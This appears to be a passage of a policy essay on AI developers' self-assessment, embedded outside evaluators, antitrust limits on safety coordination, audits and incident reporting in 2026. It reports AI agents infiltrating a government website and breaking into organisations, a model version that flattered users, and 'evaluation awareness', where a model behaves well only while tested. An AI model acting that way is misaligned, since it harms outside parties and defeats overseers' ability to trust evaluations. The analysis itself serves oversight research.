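Competitors who agree on standards may also break antitrust law. In September Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that developers could discuss certain safety matters. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

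OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic on this point. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies needed no waiver to talk about safety and cited the airline industry as a precedent. Airlines do help each other with safety, but under government rules that bind them all, so a careful airline need not worry that a rival can legally skip maintenance.

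Specifying what the companies want to agree on resolves much of this dispute. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 government statement already allows competitors to share technical information about cyberattacks. Current and former officials, including critics of an exemption, mostly think existing law leaves room for genuine safety work. But the 2014 statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate how fast they develop models or when they release them.

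In the race models, a common limit on speed reduces danger far more than one company's restraint does. An agreement among rivals to slow down might therefore help most, but it is also the form of cooperation whose legality is least certain. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control and about cyber and biological threats. That would help a developer learn from a rival's accident, but sharing information is different from agreeing to slow down. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors in November how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires a slower rollout. The Justice Department could give companies some certainty by using its existing procedure to review a specific proposal in advance.

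### Whether one accident hurts every developer

The members of INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, policed each other partly because one accident threatened them all. Brundage and colleagues find a similar pattern in the food industry. In 2008 a Chinese company sold baby formula contaminated with melamine, and thousands of babies needed hospital treatment. Shoppers distrusted all Chinese milk for at least a decade. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI failure could likewise provoke a backlash against the whole industry.

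Governments have reacted to the incidents of 2026 in roughly that way. On 10 November, Australia released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website. The same day, it announced plans for mandatory safety rules for every frontier AI company operating in the country, including OpenAI's competitors, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

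Investors seem to have reacted differently. In November, California sued OpenAI over missing safeguards and cited the Hugging Face attack. Around then Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organisations, first sold shares to the public, and they rose 17% in one day, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*. Share prices move for many reasons, so one day's rise is weak evidence, but investors probably would not have rushed to buy shares in a nuclear utility in the months after Three Mile Island.

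A rival's accident may hurt a developer by leading to stricter laws, but it may also bring the developer some of the rival's customers. Developers therefore have a weaker reason to help competitors than nuclear operators had. They also have no shared insurance scheme that makes them pay for each other's accidents. This could change if a government shut down several developers' models after one of them caused a disaster, which would put AI companies in much the same position as the nuclear operators.

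AI developers would also find peer inspection harder to copy than a shared interest in safety. INPO's inspectors included staff from other utilities, but few of those utilities competed with the one being inspected. Anthropic already redacts METR's findings, so it is unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers examine its training runs, and the AI industry has turned to outsiders instead of peers.

### Outside assessors in late 2026

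An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei committed Anthropic to using embedded evaluators in September, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work on these terms and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also using SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

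Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The second condition is hard to meet because Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and METR cannot evaluate the company without its permission.

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, according to Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Krell objects that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, while METR has six people. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents. Bank examiners also work for the government and can order a bank to change, which METR cannot do. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and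 hoped it would become standard.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners, since nobody had forced OpenAI to hire them, but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of 29 September, whose terms are less demanding.

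That accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. It is voluntary, so a company can choose an auditor it likes and ignore the findings. Anthropic's pledge probably pushed OpenAI to go further than it otherwise would have, which supports Amodei's idea of a race to the top, but the weaker accord then gave OpenAI an easier promise to keep.

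Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account, and the public evidence does not show who is right. Even a justified dismissal could make staff more cautious. Some of Boeing's deputised engineers were similarly afraid to report pressure.

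California is the furthest along of the governments discussed here. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed two laws and ordered state agencies to implement them quickly. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. New York's emissions garages also had state licences, and drivers still took their cars to lenient ones. A register can keep out unqualified auditors, but it will not stop developers from looking for the most lenient registered auditor unless someone else chooses the auditor for them.

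Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom published recommendations for further AI safety measures on 18 November. Under them, the state would write baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. If these proposals became law, a developer would no longer have sole control over its safety standards or the decision to shut down a model.

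The table sets out who has power over the assessor under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who can overrule or ignore it | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic, though METR will publish its assessments | Under way since October |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI | Four agreements signed |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company | In effect, but voluntary |
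| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided; it would set auditors' qualifications | Undecided | Planned |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | From a field of verifiers and auditors under state rules | Depends on how the state applies the laws | Signed; agencies at work |
| California's recommendations | Undecided; outside testing would be compulsory | The state could order an emergency shutdown | Proposals |
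| Australia's planned rules | Undecided; companies would have to allow independent evaluation | A new regulator could seek penalties | Announced, with no draft law |

Payment is the least settled question. Philanthropy and developers' fees have generally funded assessors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". Assessors are also scarce, which makes overlapping roles hard to avoid. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialist groups and government institutes had a few hundred full-time staff between them. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, one of the main assessors, was reportedly under consideration as a scientific adviser to the new standards authority. If she accepted, she would be advising a body that sets assessors' qualifications and was created by the companies they assess.

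BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a Paris declaration in November. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. Cohere also signed, despite its co-founder's objections to the American companies' antitrust plans. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign, and nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce the declaration.

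### Tests without an agreed standard

However well governments and companies choose assessors, there is no agreed test of whether a general-purpose AI model is safe. A carmaker, by contrast, can crash a car into a wall and compare the damage with a federal limit. Self-assessment is therefore less reliable for AI than for cars, because a developer in a hurry can reinterpret a result as well as shorten the test. Anthropic's shifting threshold for automated research is an example.

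In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a partial remedy. Developers would measure their models' capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and agree on limits not to cross until they can better understand and monitor AI. Such a limit would resemble a cap on engine power more than a crash test, because perplexity measures ability rather than safety. It would still give outsiders one number to compare across companies.

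Defenders of the comparison can reply that the older industries also started without standards. Food safety rests on more than a century of research, and the laboratories that certify toys and electrical goods took decades to develop their methods. Brundage and colleagues accept that the AI industry would have to do similar work in far less time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that assessors try to confirm or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This approach needs no universal test, but the claims have to be precise, and Brundage and colleagues find that developers' claims about their safeguards are often vague.

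Even with an agreed test, a company could design its product to pass, as Volkswagen did. Keeping the questions secret helps only up to a point. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which six AI companies chase test scores and customers choose between them. Secret questions brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests but further from it on a few. The researchers chose the simulation's rules and present the result as a hypothesis to investigate, so it is a reason for caution rather than evidence about real companies.

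### Models that change, and models nobody sells

An AI developer's sign-off is less reliable than an aircraft maker's in one respect, because the product can change quickly afterward. AI developers change models after release, sometimes without telling outside assessors beforehand, whereas Boeing could not alter every MAX in service overnight. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. At OpenAI's pace in September, an audit as long as METR's 11-week study of Anthropic could describe a product that the company had already replaced twice.

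Developers change AI systems often, but audits can allow for this by carrying an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold, with automatic checks between full reviews. The ability to change a system quickly also helps developers correct mistakes, provided they still control the model. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days, whereas Boeing needed 20 months to get the 737 MAX flying again. A developer that has published a model's files for anyone to download cannot recall them.

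Use inside the company is a bigger problem. Most of the sign-offs people cite from older industries come before a product reaches customers, but an AI model can do harm while its maker is still developing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. It adds that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo has a stake in this argument, since it hoped to become an embedded evaluator and OpenAI hired it seven weeks later. But the Hugging Face attack supports both points.

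Self-assessment at release is less reliable for AI than for a car or a medicine because some of the danger arises before release. Comparisons with other industries can still be useful if AI development is compared to operating a plant rather than selling a product. Inspectors stationed at US nuclear plants check safety on site, before electricity reaches customers. Evaluators embedded at AI developers are in a similar position but lack similar powers. California's proposal to require testing during training would move the law toward this kind of earlier oversight.

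### Victims who are not customers

Customers punish some mistakes without a regulator's help. An airline that crashes loses passengers, and Brundage and colleagues credit aviation's safety record partly to the industry's need for public trust. AI customers will likewise punish a developer for an unreliable model, and OpenAI could drop GPT-6.1 Astra partly for that reason. Customers have much less reason to punish a developer whose model helps a criminal attack someone else.

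Developers can also harm people they have never dealt with, as when OpenAI's agent infiltrated the Australian health website. The victims of a bad judgement may have no influence over the company's sales, so in this respect self-assessment is less reliable for AI than for airlines. AI is closer to diesel cars, whose exhaust harmed whoever breathed it.

Companies in other industries also harm people who are not their customers, as Uber did Elaine Herzberg and as happened to those who died in Bhopal. The remedy there is to make the company pay. California's lawsuit may show whether courts will impose a comparable cost on an AI developer. If they do, managers will have to count harm to strangers when they judge a model. But a company can pay no more than it owns, so a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed the company's assets.

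### Few accidents, and suspicious test results

Economists could study millions of emissions tests and decades of airline accidents, but the record of serious accidents for the most capable AI systems covers only months. A developer has few outcomes to check its past predictions of danger against, so its judgement is less reliable than that of an industry with a long history of failures.

Running more tests is only a partial substitute. Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent, realistic test tasks without a serious failure. Its developer can then rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 0.3%. If customers give the model a million such tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 3,000 serious failures a day. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million tests without a serious failure.

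Engineers in nuclear power and aviation study near misses as well as disasters. AI developers may have an advantage in doing this, because software keeps detailed records and engineers can replay a failure many times. A shared reporting system could collect cases like those METR documented in May, much as aviation keeps a record of hazardous events. Australia's review recommends considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents within set times, as well as legal protection for people who report near misses. Without such protection, a company that reports honestly may look more dangerous than a secretive competitor, as with the handover counts for self-driving cars.

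These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Apollo Research lists "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the reasons to distrust checks just before release. A model that recognises a test might behave well only while the test lasts. Volkswagen's engineers designed cars to do this, but an AI model could learn to spot tests without anyone intending it. Its developer could then run every test honestly and still publish a false assurance, a danger that hardly exists for a seat belt or a battery.

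Road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating because its software did not recognise them as tests. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with real internet access and found what Anthropic's checks had missed. Assessors can also examine a model's inner workings, as Transluce specialises in doing, and compare its behaviour in tests with records of its everyday use. These methods should make it harder for a model to pass by recognising the test. But unlike a car, which stays the same after it is caught, a model may learn to recognise tests when its developer trains it to stop misbehaving in them.
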